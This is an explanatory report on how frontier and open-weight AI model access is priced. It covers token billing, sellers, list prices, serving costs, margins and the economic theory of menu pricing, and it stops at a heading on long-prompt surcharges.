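# The pricing of frontier and open-weight AI models and its effect on adoption

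## How access to AI models is sold

A large language model is a computer program that reads text and writes text in reply. The companies that run these models meter each customer's use and charge by the token, a short piece of text. *Models & Pricing*, the price list of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, defines a token as the smallest piece of text that a model recognises, which can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. A short, common word usually takes one token and a long, rare one several. Moonshot AI, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, tells customers to expect three to four characters of English per token. The usual rule of thumb is that a token is three quarters of a word, so a 7,500-word contract takes about 10,000 tokens. Each developer divides text differently, so the same contract can take somewhat more or fewer tokens at another company.

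A law firm that wants summaries of such contracts could paste them one at a time into a chat application and pay a monthly subscription. If the firm wants its own software to do the work, it buys access through an API (application programming interface), a fixed format in which one program asks another for something over the internet. Each message the software sends, called a request, contains the name of a model, the text of the contract, an instruction to summarise it, and a secret key that identifies the firm's account. The reply contains the summary and a count of the tokens in both the request and the reply. Moving to another seller can take very little work. DeepSeek, for instance, accepts requests in the formats of OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the largest American developers, so a customer of either can try DeepSeek's models by changing an address, a key and a model name.

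Sellers usually charge separately for the text they receive (input) and the text the model writes (output). Moonshot's *API pricing* for Kimi, for example, charges each call for both input tokens and output tokens. Part of the reason is cost, since a model needs more computing time to write a token than to read one. The mix of input and output also varies widely between customers. The law firm's software reads a lot and writes little, while a program that drafts marketing copy does the reverse, so a single blended price would overcharge one to the benefit of the other. Customers can count the input before sending it, but they can only cap the length of the answer, which nobody knows until the model has finished.

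Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Sellers bill these reasoning tokens as output, so customers may pay for more output than they expect. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists "response and reasoning" together at one rate.

### Closed and open weights

Who may sell a model depends on who holds its weights. The weights, which make up most of a model, are numbers that the developer adjusts during training on enormous quantities of text until the model predicts that text well. Anyone who has the weights and enough suitable chips can run the model and get the same kind of answers from it.

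The developer of a closed model keeps the model's weights private, so only the developer and its licensed partners can sell access. Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini are closed. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights for anyone to download, and other companies can sell access to the model if the licence allows it.

Most buyers of open-weight models still pay somebody else to run them, because a model with open weights can still be too large for an office computer. Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot released in October 2026, has about three trillion weights. Even at one byte per weight, it needs about three terabytes of fast memory spread across many expensive chips.

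An open-weight model may be sold before its weights are published. Moonshot began selling K3.1 Pro through its own API on 23 October and scheduled the release of the weights for 4 November, as Franzen reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (2026). That schedule gave the company about twelve days as the model's main seller before rivals could download it.

### Four kinds of seller

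The law firm can send its contract by four routes, and the money takes a different path on each.

The most direct way for a firm to buy access is to open an account with the model's developer, which runs the model on its own computers and charges for the tokens used. DeepSeek deducts each charge from a balance that the customer has paid in beforehand. Moonshot bills for API use as it happens and doesn't sell an API subscription. Google Cloud charges only for requests that succeed, with an exception since 13 November 2026: if a Gemini 4 answer runs past 32,000 tokens and the connection then times out, the customer pays for the tokens it could retrieve. Google also lets developers use certain models free within limits, and in return uses what they send to improve its products, so a law firm with confidential contracts would probably decline the offer.

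The second route is through a cloud company, a large business that rents out computing and storage. Anthropic sells its most capable generally available model through Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry, and on its own platform, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. The cloud company does not always run the model. Google Cloud, for example, offers one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. Either way, the law firm pays the cloud company on the same invoice as its servers and storage, and the cloud company pays the developer under terms they seldom publish.

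Cloud providers rarely list AI models at lower prices than the developers charge directly. According to the price tracker CloudPrice, Amazon sells OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at OpenAI's own price of $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, or for 10% more through a second Amazon endpoint. Firms that buy through a cloud provider gain convenience, and perhaps a discount they have already negotiated. Google Cloud, for example, lowers the price of eligible products for customers who commit to a level of spending.

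An independent host is a company that runs other developers' models on its own or rented chips. This route exists chiefly because of open weights. A host such as the American company Together AI can download Kimi K3.1 Pro and sell access to it under its own name. The law firm then pays Together AI, and Moonshot receives only what the licence or a separate agreement entitles it to, which may be nothing. Together AI's *Moonshot Kimi K3.1 Pro API* (2026) lists prices of $2 for input and $10 for output, the same as Moonshot charged at launch.

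The last way to buy access is through a router, a service such as OpenRouter that offers many models and hosts through a single account. When a firm sends a contract to the router, the router forwards it to a developer or a host and returns the answer. The firm pays the router, which pays whoever ran the model. Routers make it easy to compare sellers or to switch when one fails, but they add another company that handles the text.

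Router prices can differ from the developer's in either direction. EvoLink, a reseller of this type, has offered Claude Fable 5, an earlier Anthropic model, at $9 and $45 when Anthropic charged $10 and $50. EvoLink must either buy tokens for less than the published rate or accept a loss to win customers. Customers who depend on a middleman also risk losing access if it shuts down. GitHub Models, which gave software developers one API for many providers' models, had shut down by late August 2026. The programmer Simon Willison found out when one of his automated jobs stopped working (Willison, 2026, *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*).

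### List prices in early December 2026

A list price is the published price per million tokens, before any discount. The list prices below are in US dollars and apply to ordinary-speed processing with no restriction on the country where it takes place. The cached input column gives the lower rate for text that the seller has recently processed for the same customer, such as long instructions repeated at the start of every request.

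Google launched Gemini 4 Argon at introductory prices of $2 for input and $10 for output, and scheduled both to double on 1 December. The increase took effect that day, as Faisal reported in *Google Doubles Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon Prices as Introductory Rates End* (2026), and the price of cached input also doubled, from $0.10 to $0.20. Gemini 4 Carbon, a related model that Google tuned for longer reasoning, costs the same, and its prices rose on the same date.

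Most of the other figures for closed models come from the sellers, in OpenAI's *Flagship models* and Anthropic's product pages, including *Claude Opus 5.5* and *Claude Haiku 5.5*. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, the table uses the launch price given in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026). Together AI charges the same price. For Meta's Muse Ember, the table uses the price Willison recorded on 10 November.

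| Model | Input | Cached input | Output | Price from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8.00 | $0.20 | $40.00 | Anthropic |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8.00 | $0.40 | $40.00 | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | Anthropic |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4.00 | $0.20 | $20.00 | Google Cloud |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2.00 | $0.10 | $10.00 | OpenAI |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | $2.00 | reduced rate | $10.00 | Willison |
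| DeepSeek V4 Pro, peak hours | $1.32 | $0.044 | $3.96 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, off-peak | $0.66 | $0.022 | $1.98 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, peak hours | $0.44 | $0.014 | $1.32 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, off-peak | $0.22 | $0.007 | $0.66 | DeepSeek |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | OpenAI |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.01 | $0.50 | Anthropic |
| Muse Ember | $0.10 | $0.004 | $0.50 | Willison |

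The DeepSeek rows date from September 2026, earlier than the rest of the table. By late October the company had a newer model, V4.1 Flash, so its current rates may differ. DeepSeek is the only seller in the table whose prices depend on the time of day. Its peak rates, which apply on weekday mornings in Universal Time (the working day in China), are twice its off-peak rates.

The bottom three prices apply only to fairly short requests. Anthropic multiplies both Haiku rates by five once a prompt passes 100,000 tokens. Meta triples Ember's rates above 200,000 tokens. OpenAI doubles Luna's input price and raises its output price by half above 272,000 tokens. These increases don't affect the law firm's contract, but they would matter to someone who submits whole books.

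Several competing models have identical prices for fresh input and for output: Fable 5.2 matches GPT-6.2 Astra, Opus 5.5 matches Argon, Sol matches Kimi K3.1 Pro, and the three cheapest models match one another. Any price differences within these groups are for cached input, where Astra's rate is twice Fable's. The most expensive models cost 80 times as much as the cheapest. Every seller charges five times as much for output as for input, except DeepSeek, which charges three times as much.

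The lowest prices in the table for uncached input and output are for closed models. DeepSeek's V4 Flash, an open-weight model known for low prices, costs more than twice as much as Luna or Haiku for uncached input and about a third more for output, even off-peak. It is cheaper than those two only for cached input.

### A simple bill

Suppose the law firm sends its 10,000-token contract and gets back a 1,000-token summary, about 750 words. The bill is the input tokens times the input price, plus the output tokens times the output price, all divided by a million.

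On Claude Fable 5.2, a frontier model (one of the most capable on sale), the input costs 10,000 × $8 ÷ 1,000,000, or 8 cents, and the output costs 1,000 × $40 ÷ 1,000,000, or 4 cents, for a total of 12 cents. The same request costs 3 cents on GPT-6.2 Sol, from the middle of the table (2 cents for input and 1 cent for output), and 0.15 cents on Claude Haiku 5.5 (0.1 cents for input and 0.05 cents for output). For ten thousand contracts, the firm would pay $1,200 with Fable, $300 with Sol or $15 with Haiku.

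In all three cases, the contract the firm sends as input makes up two thirds of the bill. An output token costs five times as much as an input token, but the firm sends ten times as many tokens as it gets back.

Reasoning can make output the largest part of the bill, even when the summary is no longer than before. If the model writes 4,000 tokens of reasoning before its 1,000-token summary, the firm pays for 5,000 output tokens, and the bill rises to 28 cents on Fable, 7 cents on Sol and 0.35 cents on Haiku.

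A more extreme case comes from Willison, who tests every new model by asking it to write the code for a picture of a pelican riding a bicycle, a request of about 40 tokens. In November, Gemini 4 Carbon at its highest reasoning setting produced 20,305 output tokens in response. The picture cost him 20.31 cents, including less than a hundredth of a cent for the input. At the rates in force since 1 December, it would cost about 41 cents.

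## What a token costs to serve

When the law firm pays 12 cents for a summary from Claude Fable 5.2, part of the money covers the computer time the request used. The rest is the seller's margin, which has to cover training, research, staff and any profit. Sellers rarely publish the split, but outsiders can estimate the cost of serving from the chips' speed, their rental price and how much work customers send.

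### Reading the input and writing the output

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, the chips process all 10,000 tokens of the contract in parallel. They keep the intermediate results in memory, in the KV cache, so they don't have to process the contract again for every word of the summary.

The second stage, decode, produces the answer one token at a time. Each new token depends on the one before it, so the chips can't work on the whole summary at once. They run the model to get one token, add it to the text, and repeat until the answer is complete. A 1,000-token summary takes about 1,000 runs, while reading the contract takes one, or a handful if the server splits a long text into pieces.

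Prefill and decode require about the same arithmetic per token. *A Theory of Training Profit-Optimal LLMs* (Hao and Merrill, 2026) uses the standard approximation of two operations per model weight for each token. The stages differ in memory traffic, because the chips have to fetch the weights from memory on every run. One fetch is enough for thousands of tokens during prefill, but it yields only one token during decode for a single customer, so the processors are idle most of the time.

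Take a server whose memory can deliver 50 terabytes a second, and a model with a trillion weights of one byte each. Fetching the weights takes a fiftieth of a second, so the server can write at most 50 tokens a second for one customer, however fast its processors are. (Many large models use only some of their weights for any one token. They run faster, but the same limit applies to the weights they do use.)

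DeepSeek published figures from its own servers on 1 March 2025. A server with eight Nvidia H800 chips could process about 73,700 input tokens a second or generate about 14,800 output tokens, a ratio of five to one. But DeepSeek counted cached text as input, and more than half of its input was cached. Excluding cached text, the servers processed input only a little more than twice as fast as they generated output.

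PitchBook's *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (2026), a note from a company that sells data on private firms, attributes the higher price of output to "physics rather than a margin choice". Physics does explain why output costs more, but sellers have some freedom in setting the ratio between output and input prices. At the time of the note, in the third quarter of 2026, OpenAI charged six times as much for output as for input on its Sol and Luna models. It has since moved to five times, and DeepSeek charges three times as much.

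### Many customers on one server

Serving one customer at a time would be very expensive. If the server above costs $24 an hour and generates 50 tokens a second, it produces 180,000 tokens an hour, at $133 per million. That is more than three times what Anthropic charges for output from Fable.

Sellers get around this by batching, which means generating many customers' replies at the same time. Each fetch of the weights yields one token for every customer in the batch. Suppose the server generates a single reply at 50 tokens a second, but can handle 250 replies at once at 40 tokens a second each. Batching raises its total output 200-fold, to 10,000 tokens a second, and each customer waits 25% longer for the full reply.

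Batch size is limited because each customer's text has its own KV cache, which takes up memory and which the chips must fetch separately at every step. As the batch grows, each step takes longer, and eventually the memory is full. Long documents fill it sooner, so fewer customers fit on the server. This may be part of why some sellers raise their rates for long prompts.

Zhou, Kourabi and Patel's *DeepSeek Debrief* (2025), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, treats the price of a token as the result of three choices: how long the customer waits for the first token, how fast the rest arrive, and how much text the model can hold at once. In their tests of AMD and Nvidia chips, serving more customers on each chip lowered the cost per token but increased the waiting time.

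One comparison covered companies that sold access in May 2025 to R1, DeepSeek's open-weight reasoning model. DeepSeek's own service was cheap, but customers waited many seconds for the first token. Microsoft's Azure charged two and a half times as much and began to answer about 25 seconds sooner. Two smaller hosts, Parasail and Friendli, charged $2 to $4 per million tokens and began to answer almost immediately. DeepSeek also limited requests to 64,000 tokens, while some hosts allowed more than two and a half times as many at the same price.

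Zhou and colleagues concluded that DeepSeek deliberately processed requests in large batches to keep as many chips as possible for research. They suspected that a chip shortage had moved Anthropic toward larger batches too, because the output speed of Claude Sonnet 4 had fallen by 40% since its launch, to just above 45 tokens a second. Both explanations are inferences, since outsiders can measure speeds and prices but not batch sizes. Buyers comparing hosts of the same open-weight model may find that a difference in price reflects a difference in speed.

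### Busy and idle servers

A host that rents a server pays by the hour, whether or not customers use it. At $24 an hour and 10,000 tokens a second, a fully used server generates 36 million tokens an hour, so a million tokens cost $24 ÷ 36, or $0.67. If customers use only 30% of its capacity, the server generates 10.8 million tokens for the same $24, and a million tokens cost $2.22.

| Load | Tokens written per hour | Cost per million tokens |
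|---|---|---|
| 100% | 36 million | $0.67 |
| 60% | 21.6 million | $1.11 |
| 30% | 10.8 million | $2.22 |
| 10% | 3.6 million | $6.67 |

At a price of $1.50 per million tokens, this host would keep 56% of its revenue at full load and break even at 44% load. At 30% load, it would lose 72 cents on every million tokens it sold. The cost of serving a token therefore depends on how busy the chips are. Few hosts can keep their chips full all day, because demand varies and they need enough servers for their busiest hours. In early 2025, DeepSeek partly addressed this by moving servers to research and training at night, when fewer customers were active.

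The speed of the server matters as much as the load, and it can vary a great deal on identical hardware. *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), another SemiAnalysis article, reports tests of DeepSeek's R1 on Nvidia's B300 chip. Each chip handled about 1,000 tokens a second with basic software, 8,000 with two improvements in how the work was spread across chips, and 14,000 after a third change, which let the model predict several tokens at a time. The best configuration of Nvidia's newer GB300 had about 17 times the throughput of the best configuration of the older H100, while each chip cost only about 70% more to own and run, so each token cost about a tenth as much. An outsider with the right figures for rent and load can therefore still misestimate a seller's costs by a factor of ten by guessing wrong about its software or chips.

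The largest developers are in the same position, with much longer contracts. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of computing purchases and leases, about half of it due before 2031, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile that draws on Anthropic's stock market filings. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic's customers can leave at any time, and that the commitments would put heavy pressure on its margins if demand slowed.

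Unexpectedly high demand can be expensive too, because a seller that runs out of chips has to rent more at short notice. Anthropic spent $5 billion on short-term computing capacity in the third quarter of 2026, at higher prices than it pays under its long contracts. It went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter to an operating loss of $567 million in the third, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. According to Sacra, about $2 billion of charges for matching charitable donations also contributed to the loss, and without them Anthropic would have made an operating profit.

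### The cost of training

Serving costs grow with every token sold, but training costs do not. A developer pays for training before it sells the first token, and the bill stays the same however many tokens customers buy.

Hao and Merrill combine the computation used for training and serving in one formula. For a model with *n* weights, training on *d* tokens takes about 6*nd* operations, and serving *t* tokens takes about 2*nt*. The two are equal when *t* is three times *d*, so a model trained on 30 trillion tokens reaches that point after processing 90 trillion tokens for customers. For comparison, customers sent 27 trillion tokens a week through OpenRouter in March 2026, across all the models offered there (He, Chen and colleagues, *Token Economics for LLM Agents*, 2026).

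The formula covers only the training run that produced the model. It leaves out failed experiments, researchers' salaries and the price of data, so the full cost of developing a model is higher.

The developer can recover all of this only from its margin on tokens. If developing a model costs $1 billion and the developer keeps $1 on each million tokens after serving costs, it has to sell 1,000 trillion tokens to break even. It also has to sell them quickly. *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts* (Azhar, 2026) found that models no more than six months old brought in over 80% of Anthropic's revenue. An independent host that downloads an open-weight model has no development cost to recover, so it can stay in business on a much thinner margin.

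### The markup rule

Economists have a standard rule for the most profitable price:

(price − marginal cost) / price = 1 / elasticity

Marginal cost is the seller's cost of supplying one more unit, here another million tokens. The elasticity is the percentage by which sales rise when the seller cuts its price by one per cent. The left side of the equation is the margin on that extra million tokens. The seller should take a smaller margin when customers respond more readily to the price.

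With a marginal cost of $0.67 and an elasticity of 2, the margin should be 50% of the price, which gives a price of $1.33. With an elasticity of 4, the margin falls to 25% and the price to $0.89. With an elasticity of 1.25, the margin rises to 80% and the price to $3.33.

The rule works because, at $1.33, a small price change leaves profit roughly the same. A one per cent cut loses the seller 1.33 cents on every million tokens it was already selling. With an elasticity of 2, the cut also raises sales by two per cent, and each extra million tokens brings in 67 cents more than it costs to serve. Two per cent of 67 cents is about 1.33 cents, so the gain offsets the loss. The seller would gain by lowering any higher price or raising any lower one.

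The rule also follows from Hao and Merrill's model, in which a single company sells tokens without competitors. To sell *t* tokens, the company has to charge a price *p* = *A* − *δt*, where *A* rises with the quality of the model and *δt* is the reduction needed to find enough buyers. If each token costs *c* to serve and training costs *F*, the profit is:

(*A* − *δt*)*t* − *ct* − *F*

Profit is highest where one more token adds nothing to it, which means *A* − 2*δt* − *c* = 0, or *p* − *c* = *δt*. The elasticity along this demand line is *p*/(*δt*), so dividing *p* − *c* = *δt* by *p* gives the markup rule.

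The training cost *F* drops out of the calculation because it doesn't change with *t*. Once a model exists, its training cost therefore doesn't affect the most profitable price. A seller that charged more than that price to recover its training costs would lose more from reduced sales than it gained from the higher price. Training costs matter earlier, when the developer decides whether the expected margin will be large enough to make the model worth training.

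The elasticity in the rule is the one a particular seller faces, so it includes customers who move to a competitor as well as those who buy fewer tokens altogether. Where customers can switch by changing little more than an API address and key, this elasticity can be high even if total demand for AI barely responds to price.

Marginal cost is also harder to pin down than the formula suggests, because it depends on whether the host has spare capacity. Another million tokens cost almost nothing beyond some electricity if a server the host already rents is half empty, but at least $0.67 if it must rent a new one to meet the extra demand. The lower figure is the right one for deciding whether to offer a short-term discount, and the higher one for setting a price that will last a year.

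The rule assumes that the seller can supply everything customers want at the chosen price, so it fails when chips are scarce. If the servers are already full, selling more tokens to one customer leaves fewer for the others, and the seller can raise the price until demand fits the capacity. Nishball and colleagues argued in May 2026 that no single developer had enough chips to serve everyone, so developers of frontier models could charge according to what the work was worth to the buyer. The rent on Nvidia's H100 under one-year contracts had risen by 40% from its low point in October 2025, which fits their account. The rule still holds if the marginal cost includes the lost sale, but then that cost can't be worked out from the seller's bill for chips.

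The rule also fails when a seller prices for growth. It gives the price that earns the most now, but a company may accept less now to win customers who will pay more later. Google's introductory prices for Gemini 4 Argon look like a mild case. A price below marginal cost is a clearer sign of pricing for growth, since the rule can never produce one. PitchBook asserted that the lowest prices on the market were below serving cost in the third quarter of 2026, and that borrowed money covered the difference.

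### Evidence on margins

DeepSeek's note of March 2025 is still the most detailed account of serving costs from any seller. It covers 24 hours on 27 and 28 February, when DeepSeek used an average of 1,814 chips to serve its V3 and R1 models. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, the chips cost $87,072 for the day. They processed 608 billion input tokens and generated 168 billion output tokens, which would have brought in $562,027 if every user had paid R1's list price. DeepSeek gave the profit as 545% of cost, which is about 85% of revenue, the more usual way to state this margin.

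DeepSeek called the $562,027 in revenue theoretical. It took in much less because its website and app were free, V3 was cheaper than R1, and API customers got a discount at night. Its costs included rent for the chips serving customers but not training, research or salaries. The figures show that R1's list price, $0.55 for input and $2.19 for output, was several times the cost of serving it on busy machines, but not that DeepSeek made money.

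Outsiders had to rely on estimates for Anthropic until late 2026. Nishball and colleagues put its gross margin on inference (the share of revenue left after paying for the chips used to answer customers) at 38% at the start of the year and over 70% by 1 May. They credited most of the rise to cheaper serving. SemiAnalysis builds such estimates from the bottom up, by product, subscription tier and type of customer, and sells the underlying model to investors. PitchBook (2026) used a different method, based on data on computing, and estimated a much lower gross margin of about 44% for the second quarter.

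Anthropic then published its accounts in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before selling shares to the public. In the first half of 2026 it had revenue of $16.286 billion and spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). That left 45% of revenue. An amendment in November added the third quarter, with revenue of $16.956 billion and computing costs of $9.863 billion.

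| Seller and period | Source | What the figure measures | Share of revenue left |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, 27–28 February 2025 | DeepSeek | Theoretical revenue minus rent of chips in use | 85% |
| Anthropic, start of 2026 | Nishball and colleagues | Estimated gross margin on inference | 38% |
| Anthropic, by 1 May 2026 | Nishball and colleagues | Estimated gross margin on inference | over 70% |
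| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | PitchBook | Estimated gross margin | about 44% |
| Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | Sacra | Revenue minus all computing and infrastructure | 52% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Sacra | Revenue minus all computing and infrastructure | 42% |
| Anthropic, third quarter of 2026 | Sacra | Revenue minus all operating costs | −3% |

The 52% and 42% are calculated from totals that Sacra took from the filing, and Sacra warns against reading them as gross margins. The computing bill includes work other than answering customers, such as training new models. Counting only the chips that serve customers would leave a larger share, though including other costs of supplying customers, such as support staff, would reduce it somewhat.

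This makes PitchBook's 44% look too low. It would be right only if Anthropic had nearly $1 billion of other supply costs in the second quarter, on top of its entire computing bill. The SemiAnalysis estimate of a 70% margin fits the accounts better. At that margin, serving customers would have cost about $3.5 billion of the $5.6 billion that Anthropic spent on computing that quarter, leaving $2.1 billion for training and everything else. The accounts are consistent with that split but don't confirm it.

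The title of Palazzolo's press article *Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics* gives a higher figure. Computing and infrastructure took 55% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of the year, so an 85% margin on that revenue would have to leave out nearly three quarters of the computing bill, and can't be what the company keeps after paying for its chips.

If Anthropic had enough chips to serve every customer willing to pay its prices, the markup rule would imply an elasticity of demand of about 1.4 at a margin of 70%, and about 2.3 at a margin of 44%. But in the third quarter, Anthropic was paying extra to find more chips.

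## Why one seller offers many prices

The markup rule gives one best price for one product. But OpenAI charges $4 to $24 per million uncached input tokens for GPT-6.2 Astra, depending on how soon the customer needs the answer, and much less for smaller models. Some of this variation reflects cost, and the rest comes from differences between customers. A summary may be worth $50 to a law firm and 50 cents to a student, so a seller with a single price either loses the student or undercharges the firm.

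Economists call it price discrimination when a seller's prices are out of proportion to its costs. Suppose a fast version of a model costs 1.5 times as much to serve as the ordinary version. A price 1.5 times as high would reflect only the extra cost, but a price three times as high would also take advantage of some customers' willingness to pay more for speed.

Sellers rarely know which customers would pay more. OpenAI can find out for a few specialised models, because customers have to apply for access. It charges $20 for input and $100 for output on GPT-6 Cyber, twice the price of GPT-6 Astra. But its version of GPT-6.2 Astra for legal work costs the same as the ordinary version. It is not publicly known whether Cyber also costs more to serve.

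When sellers can't tell which customers would pay more, they can use versioning, which means offering several versions at different prices and letting customers choose. The versions need not differ in production cost. A seller may make one version worse on purpose so that customers who can afford the better one don't buy the cheaper one. Economists call the worse version a damaged good.

### Two buyers and two models

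Suppose a seller has a strong model and a cheap one, and its two customers are the law firm and a bookshop that wants descriptions for its website. The seller can also limit the cheap model, for instance by slowing it down. Limiting it saves no money in this example. The table shows what a month's work is worth to each customer and what it costs the seller to provide.

| | Strong model | Cheap model | Limited cheap model |
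|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the law firm | $100 | $70 | $35 |
| Value to the bookshop | $45 | $40 | $30 |
| Cost to serve | $20 | $5 | $5 |

If the seller could tell the customers apart, it would charge the firm $100 for the strong model and the bookshop $40 for the cheap one, for a profit of $80 + $35 = $115. But if both customers can buy either model, the firm can pay $40 for the cheap model, which is worth $70 to it, and gain $30. The firm will choose the strong model only if it gains at least as much from that, so the seller can charge at most $70 for the strong model. Profit falls to $50 + $35 = $85.

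Now the seller makes the cheap model worse by limiting it. The bookshop will pay only $30 for it, but the law firm would gain only $5 by switching to it, so the seller can charge $95 for the strong model. Profit from the bookshop falls by $10 to $25, and profit from the law firm rises by $25 to $75, for a total of $100. If the seller withdrew the cheap model altogether, its profit would be only $80.

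The result depends on the mix of customers. With three bookshops for every law firm, the seller earns $155 with the full cheap model and $150 with the limited one, so it has no reason to limit the model. Competition also discourages limiting it. If a rival sells an equally good cheap model for $40, the law firm can get its $30 gain by buying from the rival, and limiting the model only drives the bookshop away.

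### Many buyers with many tasks

Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin (2025), in *The Economics of Large Language Models*, work out the best menu for a seller whose customers each have many tasks. In their main example, a customer who spends *x* input tokens and *y* output tokens on task *i* gets this much value from it:

*w*ᵢ · *x*^α · *y*^β

The weight *w*ᵢ measures how much the customer cares about the task. The exponents α and β are positive and add up to less than one, so each extra token helps less than the one before. The full model also covers fine-tuning, which is extra training on the customer's own examples.

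The seller can't see the tasks, so it sells total amounts of input and output, *X* and *Y*, and the customer divides them. Customers do best by giving more tokens to tasks with higher weights. Once they have done so, the total value is θ · *X*^α · *Y*^β, where

θ = (sum of *w*ᵢ^(1/(1−α−β)) over all tasks)^(1−α−β)

This number, θ, is all the seller needs to know about a customer. When α and β both equal a quarter, a firm with 400 contracts of weight 1 and a firm with 100 contracts of weight 2 both have a θ of 20, so they would buy the same number of tokens at any given prices.

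The seller knows how θ varies among its customers, but not which customer has which θ. Write *Q* for *X*^α · *Y*^β, the amount of useful service, and *C*′(*Q*) for the cost of supplying slightly more of it. A seller that could see θ would keep adding service until θ = *C*′(*Q*). One that can't should stop earlier, at

θ − (1 − *F*(θ)) / *f*(θ) = *C*′(*Q*)

Here *F*(θ) is the share of customers at or below θ, and *f*(θ) is the density of customers at θ. The subtracted term arises for the same reason as the $25 in the bookshop example. If the seller improves its offer to customers at θ, everyone above θ finds that offer more attractive too, so the seller has to lower their prices to keep them on larger plans. The largest customer gets the full amount because nobody is above them. Other customers get less than they would if the seller knew their θ, and the smallest get no offer worth taking.

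With only two kinds of customer, the left side is the low-value customer's gain minus the product of two numbers, the difference between the two customers' gains and the number of high-value customers per low-value customer. Removing the limit on the cheap model is worth $10 to the bookshop and $35 to the law firm. With one bookshop per law firm, the left side is 10 − 25 = −15, so the seller keeps the limit. With three bookshops per law firm, it is 10 − 25/3, or about 1.67, so the seller removes the limit.

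The seller can put all this into practice with a menu of plans, each with a fixed fee and a price per token. The token price is the cost of the token multiplied by θ / (θ − (1 − *F*)/*f*). In one of the paper's examples, where θ runs from 0 to 1, the plans look like this, with fees in the same arbitrary units as value:

| Customer's θ | Price per token | Fixed fee |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | no suitable plan | none |
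| 0.50 | 2 × cost | 0.08 |
| 0.67 | 1.33 × cost | 0.17 |
| 1.00 | 1 × cost | 0.71 |

Light users choose a plan with a low fee and expensive tokens, and heavy users choose one with a high fee and cheap tokens, so each customer's choice reveals their θ. Bergemann and colleagues write in their abstract that heavier users face higher markups, but their formulas give heavier users lower markups.

The revised version, *Menu Pricing of Large Language Models* (Bergemann, Bonatti and Smolin, 2025), describes the best menu as a set of prepaid budgets, which customers spend on tokens priced at marginal cost. *Optimal Pricing of Cloud Services* (2025) points out that a seller can also turn the fixed fee into a minimum spend. This resembles the spending commitments that Google Cloud rewards with discounts.

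### Where real price lists differ

A single number θ can describe a customer only if extra tokens lose their value at the same rate in every task. If long answers helped with legal research but not with translation, two customers with the same θ could want very different plans. The menu also depends on there being one seller, a constant cost per token, and no account sharing. If customers could share accounts, a reseller such as EvoLink could buy the heavy user's plan and resell the cheap tokens to light users.

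API price lists have no fixed fee, and every customer pays the same published price per token, however much it buys. In the Toulouse School of Economics interview *How should AI be priced?* (2026), Smolin takes this as a sign that sellers are putting growth ahead of profit, because selling tokens at cost would create the most total value. But a flat price can still be far above cost. Nishball and colleagues put Anthropic's margin on inference at over 70% in May.

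McDougall and Sankaralingam (2026) show in *Pricing Time, Not Just Tokens* that flat prices can also suit a seller that wants to maximize immediate profit. In their model, serving twice as many tasks costs twice as much, and the best price per task doesn't depend on volume. Competition may be a simpler explanation, because customers who can switch easily have little reason to pay a fee in advance.

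Some prices aren't on the published list. Anthropic's *Pricing* says that discounts may be available to high-volume users, and Anthropic makes private offers to some customers who buy through Amazon. Fine-tuning has a large part in the theory, but at least one seller, OpenAI, has closed it to new users.

### Model families

OpenAI's models, from cheapest to most expensive, are Luna, Terra ($1 for input and $5 for output), Sol and Astra. Anthropic's, in the same order, are Haiku, Sonnet ($2 for input and $10 for output), Opus and Fable. Each company's most expensive model costs 80 times as much per token as its cheapest.

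Larger models cost more to serve because the arithmetic for each token grows with the number of weights in use. But if cost alone explained the price gap and Anthropic ran both models equally efficiently, Fable would have to use roughly 80 times as many weights per token as Haiku. Neither company publishes the sizes of these models. The prices of DeepSeek's two V4 models differ only threefold.

Anthropic's price history suggests that the cost of running a model isn't the whole explanation. At the end of August 2026, Haiku 4.5 was priced at $1 and $5, a tenth of the price of Fable 5. Haiku 5.5 then came out at a tenth of its predecessor's price, exactly what OpenAI was already charging for Luna. Haiku 5.5 may well be cheaper to run, but the exact match with a rival's price points to competition. Anthropic probably keeps a larger margin at the top of the range, where fewer models can do the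 work.

Google's Gemini 4 models are a clearer test. Hydrogen, the smallest, costs $1.50 and $7.50. It was 25% cheaper than Carbon in November and has been about 63% cheaper since Carbon's price doubled on 1 December, although the cost of serving the two models can hardly have changed overnight.

*Pricing Access to Dynamic Information Services* (2025) attributes model families to task specialisation and the need to recover training costs. Specialisation fits how sellers describe their models. Anthropic, for example, recommends Haiku for sorting and extracting text, and Fable for long, difficult projects. Training costs help explain which models a company builds, but under the markup rule they should not affect what it charges for them afterwards.

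A single customer may also divide its tasks among the models in a family. The developer Drew Breunig, whom Willison quoted in August, wrote that because Fable was so expensive and Opus was good enough for most code, his team began "to think about what work went where". A seller gains from this sorting even if it never deliberately makes a cheap model worse, and there is no public evidence that any of these companies has done so.

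### Surcharges on long prompts

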